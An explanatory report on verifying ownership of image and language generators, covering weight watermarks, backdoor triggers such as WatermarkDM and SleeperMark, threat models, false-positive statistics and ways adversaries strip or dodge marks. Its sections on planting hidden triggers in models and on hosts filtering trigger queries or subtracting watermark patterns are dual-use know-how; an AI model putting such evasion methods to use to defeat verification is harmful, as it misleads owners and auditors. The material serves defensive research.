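# Model ownership verification for generative models: the owner, the adversary and the verifier

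## What is model ownership verification?

Model ownership verification is the attempt to show that one AI model derives from a model someone else trained. Suppose a company spends heavily on an image generator, then releases it under a licence that forbids commercial use or has the files stolen. A rival later opens a paid service that produces very similar pictures, and claims it trained its own model. The company now has to convince an outsider, perhaps a court, that the rival's model began as a copy of its own. The similar pictures are weak evidence, because two firms that train on similar photographs may end up with similar generators.

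Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe two such disputes from 2024 in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*. In January, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model and that an employee of a business partner had leaked it. In the other case, the team behind a model named Llama3-V withdrew it after conceding that they had built it on MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without giving credit. Verification is meant for disputes in which, unlike these two, nobody with inside knowledge confirms the facts.

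### What the rival would have copied

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers used in that arithmetic. A large model has billions of them. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step until the outputs are good. Training is the expensive part, and anyone who obtains the finished weights can run the model without repeating it.

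If the rival ran an exact copy, comparing the two files would show it. More likely, the rival has fine-tuned the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights but leaves most of the model's abilities intact. A hash, a short digest used to check whether two files are identical, can't match the fine-tuned model to the original, because changing even one weight completely changes the hash. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, ruled out hashes partly for this reason.

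The image generators in most of this research are diffusion models, which *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes. Training mixes a clean image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, so the image gets noisier. The network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and the step number, and training reduces the squared error of its predictions. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise over many steps. Stable Diffusion, the usual test model in this field, runs this process on a compressed version of the image, and a separate decoder turns the result back into pixels. The user's text prompt steers the denoising through cross-attention layers.

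A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks either the most likely token or a random one drawn according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, $p(x) = \prod_i p(x^i \mid x^{<i})$. Both kinds of generator usually involve some randomness, so the same prompt can give a different result each time.

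Users routinely adapt such models, and several methods let them do so with little compute. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a few small matrices that act as a correction to them. DreamBooth fine-tunes an image generator on a handful of photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog, and ties that subject to a rare word in the prompt. Custom Diffusion adjusts only a small part of the cross-attention layers and can add several new subjects at once. *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of ownership tests for text-to-image models, classes all three as unintentional attacks because they can damage the evidence of ownership without the user meaning to. Altered weights are therefore not evidence of wrongdoing, and a useful test has to keep working after ordinary fine-tuning.

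### Watermarks and fingerprints

An owner can prepare for a dispute by putting a secret signal, called a watermark, into the model before it leaves their control. An owner who did not prepare can look for a fingerprint, an identifying trace that the model has without being altered to carry one.

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the watermark for a network's weights. They used a small classifier that sorted pictures into ten categories. They averaged the filters of one layer into a list of numbers and multiplied that list by a secret random matrix with 256 rows. Each row gave one bit, which was 1 if the product was zero or above and 0 if it was negative. During training they added a penalty that pushed the weights towards values that gave the 256 bits they wanted. A network has far more weights than it needs, so the penalty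 barely affected accuracy. The test error was 7.97% with the watermark and 8.04% without. All 256 bits survived both fine-tuning and the deletion of 65% of the layer's parameters, and deleting 80% corrupted only two bits. Writing a second watermark over the first corrupted 30.9% of the first one's bits in one layer, but only 0.4% in a deeper one.

Reading such a mark requires the weights, and a rival who runs a web service will not hand them over. Adi and colleagues avoided this problem with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into the model. They gave each of 100 abstract images a random label, such as "automobile", and trained a classifier on them along with its normal data. The marked classifier returned the assigned label for all 100 images, while an unmarked one did so for 7, roughly what guessing among ten categories would produce. The owner can therefore test a suspect model by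 submitting the images and counting how many assigned labels it returns.

Adi and colleagues also asked how much a model can change and still belong to its first owner. Their working answer was that the owner can claim the model as long as it still does its original job well and responds correctly to the secret images. A verifier can use this test to decide whether a claim succeeds, but it is a poor definition of a copy, because a thief who removed the response to the secret images would still be running stolen weights.

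Image generators allow another method, because a picture can carry a message. *CycleGANWM* (2022) describes a watermark for a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator that learns by competing against a second network. The owner reads the watermark's bits from the generated pictures. The marked generator gave 97.7% of the bits correctly, against 50.6% for the unmarked comparison, which is about what guessing would give. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to diffusion models. Its method fine-tunes the decoder for about a minute on one graphics processor, so that every picture carries a 48-bit signature. For text-to-image models, the most common design is now the backdoor again, with a secret phrase in the prompt instead of the secret images.

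Papers use the word "fingerprint" in different senses. Xu and colleagues note that it once covered only methods that leave the model unchanged, but that papers on language models increasingly use it for backdoor watermarks too. They adopt the wider sense and distinguish "intrinsic" from "invasive" fingerprints. In one part of their paper, Qi and colleagues use the word for a user-specific identifier that the generator embeds in its pictures so that a misused picture can be traced to a customer. This report uses "fingerprint" in the narrow sense, for something the owner finds in the unchanged model, and "watermark" for something the owner plants.

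### Neighbouring questions

Checking whether an AI made an image or text is different from verifying who owns a model. The tools overlap, since a mark that a generator puts in every picture is evidence about both the picture and the generator. But a content mark has to survive changes to the picture, such as cropping and compression, while an ownership mark has to survive changes to the model's weights. A marked picture found on a website also doesn't show who is running the model until someone links the picture to a rival's service.

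Dataset owners ask instead whether a developer trained on their data. A rival can scrape a company's photographs and train a model from scratch without copying the company's model weights. The standard tool for detecting this is membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a given example was in its training set. Jiang and colleagues use membership inference to verify model ownership, but argue that single examples are not enough evidence because some images are easy for any model to reconstruct. They test a whole set of private training images and compare the suspect model with independent models. Memorization of those images is evidence of copied weights only if nobody but the owner could have trained on them.

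A customer who pays for access to a large model may suspect that the provider has quietly substituted a smaller or compressed one. This dispute need not involve theft, whereas a model owner complains that someone else's model matches their own too closely.

Whether one model counts as derived from another depends partly on how researchers define independence. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, call two models independent if their training began from independent random values. Under this definition, the models remain independent even if they were trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs, a practice known as distillation. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, make the same distinction, and their score separates fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from distilled models. Neither test would therefore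 flag a model that a rival made by distillation, even if the original model's licence prohibited it.

Shared ancestry also does not show who copied whom, because two models can be related by descent from a third. For example, Zhu and colleagues confirmed from Miqu's weights that it derives from Llama 2-70B, which Meta had released openly. The firm that lost Miqu had built it on another firm's weights. An owner therefore needs dates and documents as well as a positive test.

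### How the test decides

The verifier gets a score, such as a count of matching bits, which can be high by chance. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is unrelated to the protected one. The false-positive rate is the probability that the test flags a model when the null hypothesis is true, and the true-positive rate is the share of real copies that the test flags. Raising the score threshold for flagging a model lowers both rates, so a true-positive rate means little unless the false-positive rate is reported with it.

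Fernandez and colleagues use a 48-bit signature to mark generated pictures. If a picture has no connection with the marked generator, each extracted bit should match the owner's signature half the time. The chance of 40 or more matches out of 48 is then about 1.7 in a million, and the chance of 41 or more is about 0.3 in a million. They therefore set the threshold at 41 to keep the false-alarm rate below one in a million. Even with a stricter threshold, set for one false alarm in a billion, the test detected 99% of unedited marked pictures and 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their area.

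A false-positive rate of one in a million is a common choice, partly because an owner may test many models. Suppose an owner checks 100,000 models on a public site and only one is a copy. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 1,000 of the others. At one in a million, the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.1. Fernandez and colleagues handle the same problem when they compare a picture with the signatures of 1,000 users. They raise the threshold from 41 bits to 44 to keep the overall false-positive rate the same. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) adds that large-scale users want a low rate so they can avoid checking alarms by hand.

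The other reason is that detection often comes just before legal proceedings, as Qi and colleagues point out. They regard provable limits on false positives as essential if a court is to admit the evidence. The probability that the accused is innocent also depends on how many models the owner searched and how plausible the theft was to begin with, so a false-positive rate of one in a million does not mean a one-in-a-million chance that the accused is innocent.

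Lower error rates require the watermark to be read more accurately. According to *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023), about 83% of the bits in a 100-bit mark read from a single image must be correct to keep false alarms and misses at one in 10,000 each. Keeping both at one in a million requires 90%. Many papers accept higher error rates. *CycleGANWM* reports its misses at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), which identifies language models purely from their answers to queries, detects 87.8% of related models at the same false-alarm rate. That could be enough to decide which suspects to investigate further, but it is weak evidence for an accusation.

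Testers usually calculate these tiny rates from a formula, because measuring them is hardly feasible. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark for marks in images, audio and video, reports that even with no false alarms, a tester needs 3,688 independent samples to establish a rate below one in a thousand. By the same reasoning, establishing a rate below one in a million would take about 3.7 million samples. The formula depends on its coin-toss assumption, which can fail. Fernandez and colleagues found that the bits their extractor read from ordinary, unmarked pictures were biased and correlated, and they had to correct the extractor before the formula applied.

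It also matters what the false-alarm rate applies to. In *Cert-LAS*, the one-in-a-million level applies to individual generated images. The paper's mathematical guarantee relies on a separate test of the whole model, which uses a 5% significance level, or one false alarm in twenty.

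## Who are the owner, the adversary and the verifier, and what may each of them do?

Error rates such as these hold only if the parties behave as the testers assumed. If the host of a stolen model can recognise the verifier's queries and answer them differently, a test that caught every copy in the laboratory may catch none. Researchers set out their assumptions in a threat model, a list of the parties and what each wants, knows and can do. Qi and colleagues start from what they call the classical setting, with an owner, an adversary and a trusted verification authority. They also include lawful users, who change the model too.

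### From release to verdict

The owner must choose a secret and train the model to respond to it before the model leaves the owner's control. For a text-to-image model, the secret is usually a trigger, such as a rare word in the prompt. Qi and colleagues instead use a private classifier, a second diffusion model that classifies a picture by whether "cat" or "dog" describes it better. They train the protected model to produce pictures that look normal to people but push the classifier slightly towards the wrong animal, with a target of 55% confidence in the wrong answer.

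Adi and colleagues defined the protocol as three algorithms. KeyGen produces a secret marking key $mk$ and a verification key $vk$, which the owner can publish. Mark takes a model $M$ and the marking key and returns the marked model $\hat{M}$. When a dispute arises, Verify takes both keys and the suspect model and returns 1 if the mark is present and 0 otherwise.

After marking the model, the owner releases it by publishing the weights under a licence, selling copies or running an online service. Lawful users adapt it to their own tasks. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* separates two ways an adversary can obtain the model. An insider or a hacker may copy the weights, while someone without that access can send many queries to the owner's service and train a new model on the answers. Some threat models cover only the first. Jiang and colleagues exclude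 retraining from theirs, and when they tried it, their test rejected the new model.

The adversary usually alters the copy before using it. The change may be ordinary fine-tuning, but Qi and colleagues also allow for an adversary who edits the weights specifically to destroy the watermark. The adversary then deploys the model, often through a paid service that shows outsiders only the outputs, and may claim to have built it.

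When the owner suspects a model, it turns to the authority. Qi and colleagues expect the authority to get an executable copy of the suspect model through a forensic investigation, a lawful request or the records of a hosting platform. If the authority can't get one, it has to query the service instead. The owner gives the authority the secret in confidence. The authority then adds small random changes to the suspect's weights, generates pictures and counts how often the private classifier picks the wrong animal. It does the same with a reference model that never carried the watermark. If the count is significantly higher for the suspect, the authority concludes that the suspect derives from the protected model.

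A positive result can show that a model descends from the owner's, but this protocol treats it as confirmation of a violation. That conclusion is too strong, because the watermark is meant to survive fine-tuning, so a paying customer's adapted copy carries it too. The authority still has to read the licence to find out whether anyone broke it.

### What each party wants, knows and can do

The owner wants to recognise copies without making the model worse or accusing innocent developers. It controls the model completely until release. Afterwards it keeps its own weights and the secret, but cannot control what others do with their copies. The basic protocol assumes the owner is honest about having trained the model. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* and require the authority to reject evidence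 that a malicious claimant has manufactured.

Lawful users want a model that works for their own subjects and styles. They may have the weights, but they don't know the secret and have no reason to look for it. The owner trusts them to follow the licence. The watermark must survive their fine-tuning without interfering with it. To test for interference, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their watermarked model with LoRA, DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion, and it still learned the new subjects and styles.

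The adversary wants to keep the model's quality while making the test fail. In most threat models, the adversary has the full weights and some data for further training. Jiang and colleagues allow images similar to the owner's private ones, but none of the same images, and Hu and colleagues allow a small dataset drawn from the same source as the owner's. An adversary who runs the service also controls all its inputs and outputs.

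Researchers treat the adversary as untrusted but assume that its resources are limited. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Fingerprinting Generative Adversarial Networks*, assume that it makes only moderate changes to the model that need little computing power, because otherwise stealing the model would not be worthwhile. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, assume that the adversary has no other language model of the same quality. An adversary that had one could use it to reword every answer and remove the evidence, but would not have needed to steal a model. This reasoning is sound for a thief who wants the best general model available, but weaker for one who wants a stolen model's skill in a single speciality and could reword its answers with a free, slightly worse model.

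The verifier wants the right verdict and has no stake in the outcome. The other parties trust it to run the test correctly, report the result truthfully and keep the secret. It must also be protected from interference by the adversary. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that the adversary cannot modify the verifier or interfere with the procedure, though it may alter the answers its own model returns.

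### Accepting copies and rejecting independent models

A verifier has to accept the claim when the suspect derives from the protected model and reject it when the suspect is independent. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, call a model derived if someone produced it from the source model by a transformation $T$, such as fine-tuning, merging it with another model, or quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits. An independent model is one that someone trained separately. With $V$ for the verdict, $k$ for the secret and $M$ for the protected model, the two requirements are

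$$\Pr[V(k, T(M)) = 1] \ge 1 - \beta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[V(k, M_{\text{ind}}) = 1] \le \alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate and $\beta$ is the share of copies that the test misses.

The first requirement depends heavily on which transformations count. Many papers list a few and test those. Adi and colleagues set a much higher standard, which they call unremovability. No efficient algorithm, given the marked model and the verification key, should have more than a negligible chance of producing an equally accurate model that fails the test. An adversary with enough data and computing power can always train a clean model from scratch, so they require that removing the mark take as long as training an accurate model from an arbitrary starting point, which means the adversary gains nothing from the theft.

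Qi and colleagues tested the second requirement on eleven models without the watermark. A model had to score above 0.426 to count as a copy. Nine of the eleven were fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion v1.3, v1.4 and v1.5, and they scored between 0.101 and 0.127. The protected model was itself a watermarked copy of v1.4, so comparing weights would show that these nine are closely related to it, but the watermark distinguishes it from them. The highest score, 0.312, came from Stable Diffusion XL, which is larger and less closely related. All eleven verdicts were correct, but eleven models are far too few to establish a low false-positive rate.

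The protocol also has the authority check whether a suspect model derives from one particular protected model, rather than identify its owner among many. Owners can keep their marks distinct by using different classifiers or different pairs of animals, but Qi and colleagues regard verification for large numbers of owners as an open problem.

### How much the verifier can see

With white-box access, the verifier has the suspect model's weights. With black-box access, it can send queries of its choice and read the answers. With box-free access, it sees only outputs from inputs it did not choose, such as pictures that a service has already produced.

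The weights are valuable mainly because they let the verifier run the model on its own machines, where the adversary can't filter the queries or alter the answers. Qi and colleagues need the weights because their mathematical guarantee depends on adding random changes to them. If the authority can only send queries, it can still generate pictures and run the private classifier on them, but the guarantee no longer applies.

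Jiang and colleagues imagine a judge or court with even more access. Their verifier has the weights of the protected and suspect models, along with several public reference models. It checks first whether the suspect model has memorized the owner's private training images unusually well, and then whether the owner's model has memorized them better than the references have. The references must have an independent origin and must never have been trained on those images. In the Stable Diffusion experiments, one reference was the public model that the owner had started from, which broke the independence rule but made the test harder to pass. The memorization gap between the owner's model and the references was at least 16 times its spread across the images when owners had trained their models from scratch. It was only about 2.4 to 2.7 times the spread against references that shared the Stable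 Diffusion base, just above the required 2.

An authority that can only query has less to work with. Hu and colleagues calculated how much less for classifiers. In their protocol the owner gives the authority a set of trigger inputs and a cryptographic key. If the service returns only a label, that label has to convey both the right answer and the watermark, and

$$I(\hat{Y}; Y_w \mid Y_{\text{sem}}) \le \log C - I(\hat{Y}; Y_{\text{sem}}).$$

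The left side is the information about the watermark $Y_w$ that the returned label $\hat{Y}$ can carry once the correct answer $Y_{\text{sem}}$ is known. $C$ is the number of classes. A choice among ten labels carries at most 3.3 bits, and an accurate classifier needs nearly all of them to give the correct answer. The experiments showed the same trade-off between accuracy and watermarking. Training a ten-class model to give one fixed wrong label to all the triggers cut its accuracy from 93.8% to 82.5%. Random labels lowered it by only 2.3 points, but fine-tuning then reduced the share of triggers that still worked from 92% to 16%. Also reading the probabilities of the top few labels lets the watermark carry more information. The limit matters less for image generators because a whole picture can carry far more information than a label.

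The owner is often also the verifier. Li and colleagues treat this two-party arrangement as standard, with the owner sending queries to a suspicious online service. Yang and colleagues use the same arrangement for language models. Their owner collects the suspect's answers and calculates how probable each word would have been under the protected model and under several public ones. At a 3% false-positive rate, this test detected 92.6% of the copies of one reasoning model, slightly more than the best method with access to the weights. For Llama 3.1 8B it detected only 54.2%, against 90.3% with the weights. An owner limited to queries therefore can't count on doing as well as one with access to the weights. The owner's own test is also weaker evidence for outsiders, because the owner wants a particular result.

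Some image generators don't let the verifier choose an input. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *What can Discriminator do?*, point out that many generators start from random noise. The adversary's server can sample this noise itself, so that a secret input never reaches the model. In their method, the owner examines ordinary outputs with a detector built from the discriminator, the network that trained against the generator. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking* lets a third party check pictures from the service or from social networks. The adversary can't single out the verifier's queries because they look like any customer's, but it can still process every picture it sends.

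| Who verifies | What the verifier sees | What the adversary must not know |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted authority with a copy (Qi and colleagues) | The suspect's weights, the owner's private classifier and an unmarked reference model | The private classifier |
| Court (Jiang and colleagues) | Both sets of weights, public reference models and the owner's private images | Which training images the owner set aside |
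| Authority that only queries (Hu and colleagues) | Labels or top probabilities for the trigger inputs | The trigger inputs and the key |
| Owner, by queries (Yang and colleagues) | The suspect's text, plus the weights of the owner's and reference models | The owner's secret verification mechanism |
| Owner, box-free (Huang and colleagues) | Pictures from inputs it did not choose | The owner's detector, by implication |

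### Why only the secret should be secret

The adversary can read the same papers as the owner, and Qi and colleagues have published their code. A verification method should therefore be secure even against an adversary who knows everything about it except a secret key, a requirement cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle. If the method itself had to stay secret, a leak would make it fail for every model at once. A key is easier to protect, and the owner can choose a new one for each model.

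Nasery and colleagues assume an adversary who can run the owner's algorithm and lacks only the random choices the owner made. Attacks under this assumption almost completely defeated nine of the ten published schemes they tested, so keeping the key secret is necessary but not enough. Sun and colleagues make a similar assumption. In their scheme, the owner trains a language model to write its conclusions using certain sentence patterns whenever it answers a certain kind of question, such as a mathematical one. The adversary may know this, but does not know the patterns, the questions the owner will ask or the detector's settings.

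The private classifier is supposed to be secret, but in the experiments by Qi and colleagues it was an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4, which anyone can download. Verification failed with each of five substitute classifiers, so an outsider has to find the right one, but an adversary who knew the method would surely try v1.4 first. A real owner would need a classifier that is not publicly available. The simulated attackers in the same paper, however, already had the classifier and trained the stolen model against it, so those robustness tests were tougher than the threat model requires.

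Jiang and colleagues consider what would happen if the owner's entire training set leaked. The adversary would have a probability of at most $0.1^{5000}$ of guessing which 5,000 of the 50,000 images the owner had set aside. That calculation is correct, but an adversary with all 50,000 images has other options that don't require identifying those 5,000. It could try to make the model forget the whole set, or pick a different 5,000 and present them as its own private evidence.

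### What goes wrong when the secret leaks or the authority is dishonest

Huang and colleagues compare the owner's secret test inputs to a private key in cryptography. Anyone who obtains them can train the model to stop responding to them, or use them to support a rival claim of ownership. Adi and colleagues noted that with early weight watermarks, an owner could use a key only once, because whoever learned it during verification could remove the mark.

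The adversary can learn the secret triggers without anyone leaking them, because a verifier who queries the adversary's service has to send them there. An adversary that logs its queries can later study the unusual ones and filter them out before the next test. Each test by query therefore exposes part of the secret, whereas a verifier with its own copy of the weights can test the model without revealing any triggers to the adversary.

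A dishonest authority can do more damage. It could sell the secret to the adversary, or report a wrong result that nobody without the secret could check. Adi and colleagues call a scheme privately verifiable if it can convince a third party only when that party is honest and does not release the keys. Those two conditions are much of what "trusted" means in "trusted verification authority".

*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) describes the resulting dilemma for watermarks in generated text. If the owner shows the key in court, an eavesdropper may pick it up, but if the owner keeps it hidden, the court has to accept the result on trust. The paper proposes a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner uses it to prove that it ran the detector and counted the marked words correctly, while keeping the key secret.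 Anyone can check the proof, so the owner doesn't have to trust any authority with the key. But the proof covers only the calculation, and the court still has to establish where the text came from.

*VOW* (2026), also about text, reverses the usual trust assumptions by allowing that the detection service, which holds the key, may be malicious and assuming that the auditor who brings it a text is honest. Before anyone uses the watermark, the owner publishes a signed commitment to one key and one version of the detector. The service can still refuse to answer, but the auditor can check any answer against that commitment.

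### When the model provider is the adversary

The party that built the model can also be the adversary. *AuthPrint* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) considers a company that passes an audit with a good image generator and then secretly replaces it with a cheaper one. The auditor is the verifier and acts on behalf of the customers. A model thief wants the verifier to find no connection with the original model, whereas this company wants the verifier to conclude that the original is still running.

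The auditor prepares during a certification phase, when it can send the real model as many queries as it needs. It picks a secret random list $s$ of $l$ pixel positions. It then trains a network $R$ to take a generated picture $x$ and output the pixel values at those positions. This sounds easy, since the values are in the picture, but the network learns to do it accurately only for pictures like those it trained on. Pictures from a different model throw it off slightly. Once the service is running, the auditor computes

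$$e = \frac{1}{l}\,\lVert R(x) - x_s \rVert_2^2$$

for any picture $x$ that a customer submits, where $x_s$ stands for the actual values at the secret positions. The picture passes if $e$ is below a threshold that the auditor and the company agreed beforehand.

The company knows how the protocol works, has the certified model's weights, and can submit pictures to learn whether they pass. It doesn't know the pixel positions or the network's weights. When Yao and Juarez set the threshold to accept 95% of genuine pictures, almost none from substitute models passed. Deliberate forgeries never succeeded against their method, though they always did against the baseline methods. Yao and Juarez assume that the substitute costs no more to run than the original, because the company is swapping models to save money. A company that wanted to hide something else, such as a deliberate bias, might be willing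 to pay more.

In *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026), the owner hands its model to an outside company to host and worries that the host will modify it without permission. The owner or an auditor sends test queries and sees only the top answer to each. The host can inspect every query and may have kept the original model, so it could answer queries that look like tests with the original and all others with the modified one. The threat model assumes that the host does not collude with the verifier or steal the stored test queries.

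In both cases the check depends on having the right model at the start. Yao and Juarez assume the company shows the auditor the genuine model during certification, and rely mainly on contracts and legal penalties to ensure it does. If the company presents the cheap model instead, the auditor will train its detector on it, and every picture the company later sells will pass.

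## How does an owner mark a generative model?

Where an owner puts the watermark determines what the verifier will need. If the watermark is tied to a secret prompt, the verifier must be able to send that prompt to the model. If it is in every picture the model generates, the verifier needs only some of those pictures and a decoder. If it is in the weights, the verifier needs the model file.

### A secret prompt that returns a set picture

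Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, planted the simplest kind of trigger in Stable Diffusion. Their method, which later papers call WatermarkDM, trains the model to generate one particular picture when given the meaningless prompt "[V]". The pictures they tried included a photograph of a puppet and a scannable QR code. The prompt and the picture are the secret. The verifier sends the prompt to the suspect model and checks whether it returns the picture.

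The owner starts from a finished model and fine-tunes it on that single pair. The network here predicts the clean picture instead of the noise, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\eta_t\,\lVert x_\theta(\alpha_t\tilde{x}+\sigma_t\epsilon,\ \tilde{c})-\tilde{x}\rVert_2^2\right]+\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert_1 .$$

The picture is $\tilde{x}$ and the trigger is $\tilde{c}$. The factors $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the mix of picture and random noise $\epsilon$ at step $t$, and $\eta_t$ sets how much each step counts. The last term penalises movement of the weights $\theta$ away from their original values $\hat\theta$. Without it, the model learned the QR code but drew crude pictures for every other prompt. When the penalty was too large, the weights barely moved and the QR code was unreadable. A penalty weight of $\lambda=10^{-3}$ gave a QR code that scanned and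 good pictures for other prompts.

The wording of the trigger matters too. The trigger "A photo of [V]" also produced the secret picture, but it worsened the output for ordinary prompts, since many of them contain the words "a photo of". Using a rare string alone as the trigger avoids this.

Marking a model this way takes 15 minutes on four graphics processors and needs none of the original training data, so an owner can put a different picture in each customer's copy, like a serial number.

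A person can recognise a QR code by eye, but estimating a false-positive rate requires a numerical score. Later papers compare the returned picture with the secret one using a standard similarity score and set a threshold for a match. In *SleeperMark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) chose their threshold empirically, aiming for a false-positive rate below one in a million. This threshold accepted 88.3% of the pictures from an unaltered WatermarkDM model. The false-positive rate is hard to trust, because no formula predicts how similar an unrelated picture will be, and measuring a rate that low takes millions of unmarked pictures.

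### A secret prompt that returns a hidden message

WatermarkDM stores the secret picture in much the same way as the model stores any other subject, so learning new subjects tends to overwrite it. Wang and colleagues designed SleeperMark to keep the watermark separate from anything the model draws. When the trigger "*[Z]&" is put in front of an ordinary prompt, the model draws what it would have drawn without the trigger, but with a 48-bit message hidden in the picture.

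Training has two stages. In the first, the owner trains an encoder and a decoder on 10,000 photographs. The encoder turns a message into a faint pattern $\delta$. The owner adds this pattern to a photograph's latent, the compressed version that Stable Diffusion works on, and the decoder learns to recover the message from the resulting picture. The loss penalises wrong bits and visible changes. The pattern depends only on the message, not the photograph, because a generator learns a constant pattern more easily.

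In the second stage, the owner fixes one message and teaches the generator to add its pattern whenever the trigger is present. At any denoising step $t$, the network's noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ yields an estimate of the finished latent, which follows from rearranging the noising formula:

$$\hat{z}=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

Let $\hat{z}(p)$ be this estimate for prompt $p$ from the model in training, $\hat{z}_0(p)$ the estimate from a frozen copy of the original, and $p^*$ the same prompt with the trigger in front. The loss is the average of

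$$\eta\,w_1(t)\lVert\hat{z}(p^*)-(\hat{z}_0(p^*)+\delta)\rVert^2+w_2(t)\lVert\hat{z}(p^*)-\hat{z}_0(p^*)\rVert^2+\lVert\hat{z}(p)-\hat{z}_0(p)\rVert^2 .$$

The term with $\delta$ makes the model add the pattern when the trigger is present. The middle term makes it otherwise follow the original model, and the last term keeps its output for ordinary prompts unchanged. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ always add to one. At step 50, when little noise remains, $w_1$ is 0.88, and at step 450 it is 0.12. The original model therefore determines the picture's composition while the picture is still mostly noise, and the pattern is added near the end.

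The trigger appears in front of thousands of different prompts and always has the same effect. The supplement to *SleeperMark* (2025) hypothesizes that the model can therefore learn the trigger as something unrelated to content, and that this is why the watermark lasts. The owner changes only the attention layers in the second half of the network. Changing those in the first half also embedded the message, but it noticeably altered the pictures.

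To verify ownership, the owner sends prompts containing the trigger, converts the returned pictures back to latents with the original encoder, and decodes the message. Without an attack, the decoder read 99.24% of the bits correctly.

DeepFloyd-IF is a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. It generates a small picture and enlarges it in two stages. A mark in the small picture would have to survive a sixteenfold enlargement, so Wang and colleagues marked the first enlarging stage instead. Because a constant pattern is easier to see in pixels than in a latent, they also trained a critic network to detect marked pictures and penalised the encoder when the critic succeeded.

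Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the constant pattern leaves traces. Someone who learned the trigger could generate many pictures with and without the trigger and estimate the pattern from the average difference. They could then subtract the pattern from a stolen model's pictures or, worse, add it to pictures from a model that was not stolen.

### How many bits have to match

If each bit from an unmarked picture matches the owner's message with probability one half, independently of the others, the chance of at least $T$ matches out of $n$ is

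$$P(\text{matches}\ge T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{i=T}^{n}\binom{n}{i}.$$

This formula gives the threshold of 41 matches out of 48 that Fernandez and colleagues use. Of about 281 trillion possible 48-bit strings, 465,174,935 match the owner's message in at least 40 places, which is more than one in a million. Only 87,825,941, or 0.31 in a million, match in at least 41. SleeperMark also uses 48 bits and has the same threshold, since it accepts "more than $k$" matches with $k=40$. At this threshold, 99.9% of the pictures from its marked Stable Diffusion model passed.

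A message must have at least 20 bits even if every bit is read correctly, because the chance of 20 bits matching at random is $2^{-20}$, just under one in a million. Longer messages allow more errors. In a 48-bit message, 85% of the bits must match, while in a 100-bit message only 74% must.

The weak point is the assumption that bits decoded from an unmarked image behave like independent, fair coin tosses. The *SleeperMark* supplement checks this by decoding 10,000 ordinary photographs, and finds that each bit averages close to one half, with little correlation between bits. The check is sensible, but in a dispute the unmarked images would come from another company's generator, responding to a prompt that starts with "*[Z]&", and could have patterns that photographs lack. A verifier should run the same test on images from several unmarked generators, with that trigger in the prompts.

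The calculation also covers only one picture, whereas the accusation concerns a model. If a claimant generated 5,000 pictures and treated a single match as proof, the chance of a false alarm would rise to about one in 640. Requiring most of the pictures to match lowers that chance, as long as errors in different pictures are independent. But if an innocent generator's pictures all share a feature that biases the decoder towards the owner's message, collecting more of them won't help.

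### Odd prompts stand out

A host that recognises the trigger can refuse the prompt, or delete the trigger and return an ordinary picture. Qi and colleagues tested how conspicuous the triggers are by auditing both diffusion methods.

They first examined the prompts with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For each word they computed its surprisal, which is higher for less likely words, once given the preceding words ($m_i$) and once without any context ($q_i$). The suspicion score for a prompt is

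$$S_{\text{in}}=\sigma\!\left(\max_i \frac{m_i}{q_i}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Prompts with WatermarkDM's trigger scored 96.42%, and those with SleeperMark's scored 95.81%.

The next test compares how much the pictures vary when generated several times from the suspicious prompt and several times from the same prompt without the trigger. WatermarkDM returns the same secret picture every time it sees the trigger, so those pictures barely vary, and it scored 93.30%. SleeperMark's pictures vary as much as ordinary ones, and it scored 2.45%. Hiding the message in a normal picture therefore works against this test, but it doesn't protect a trigger that the host can spot in the prompt.

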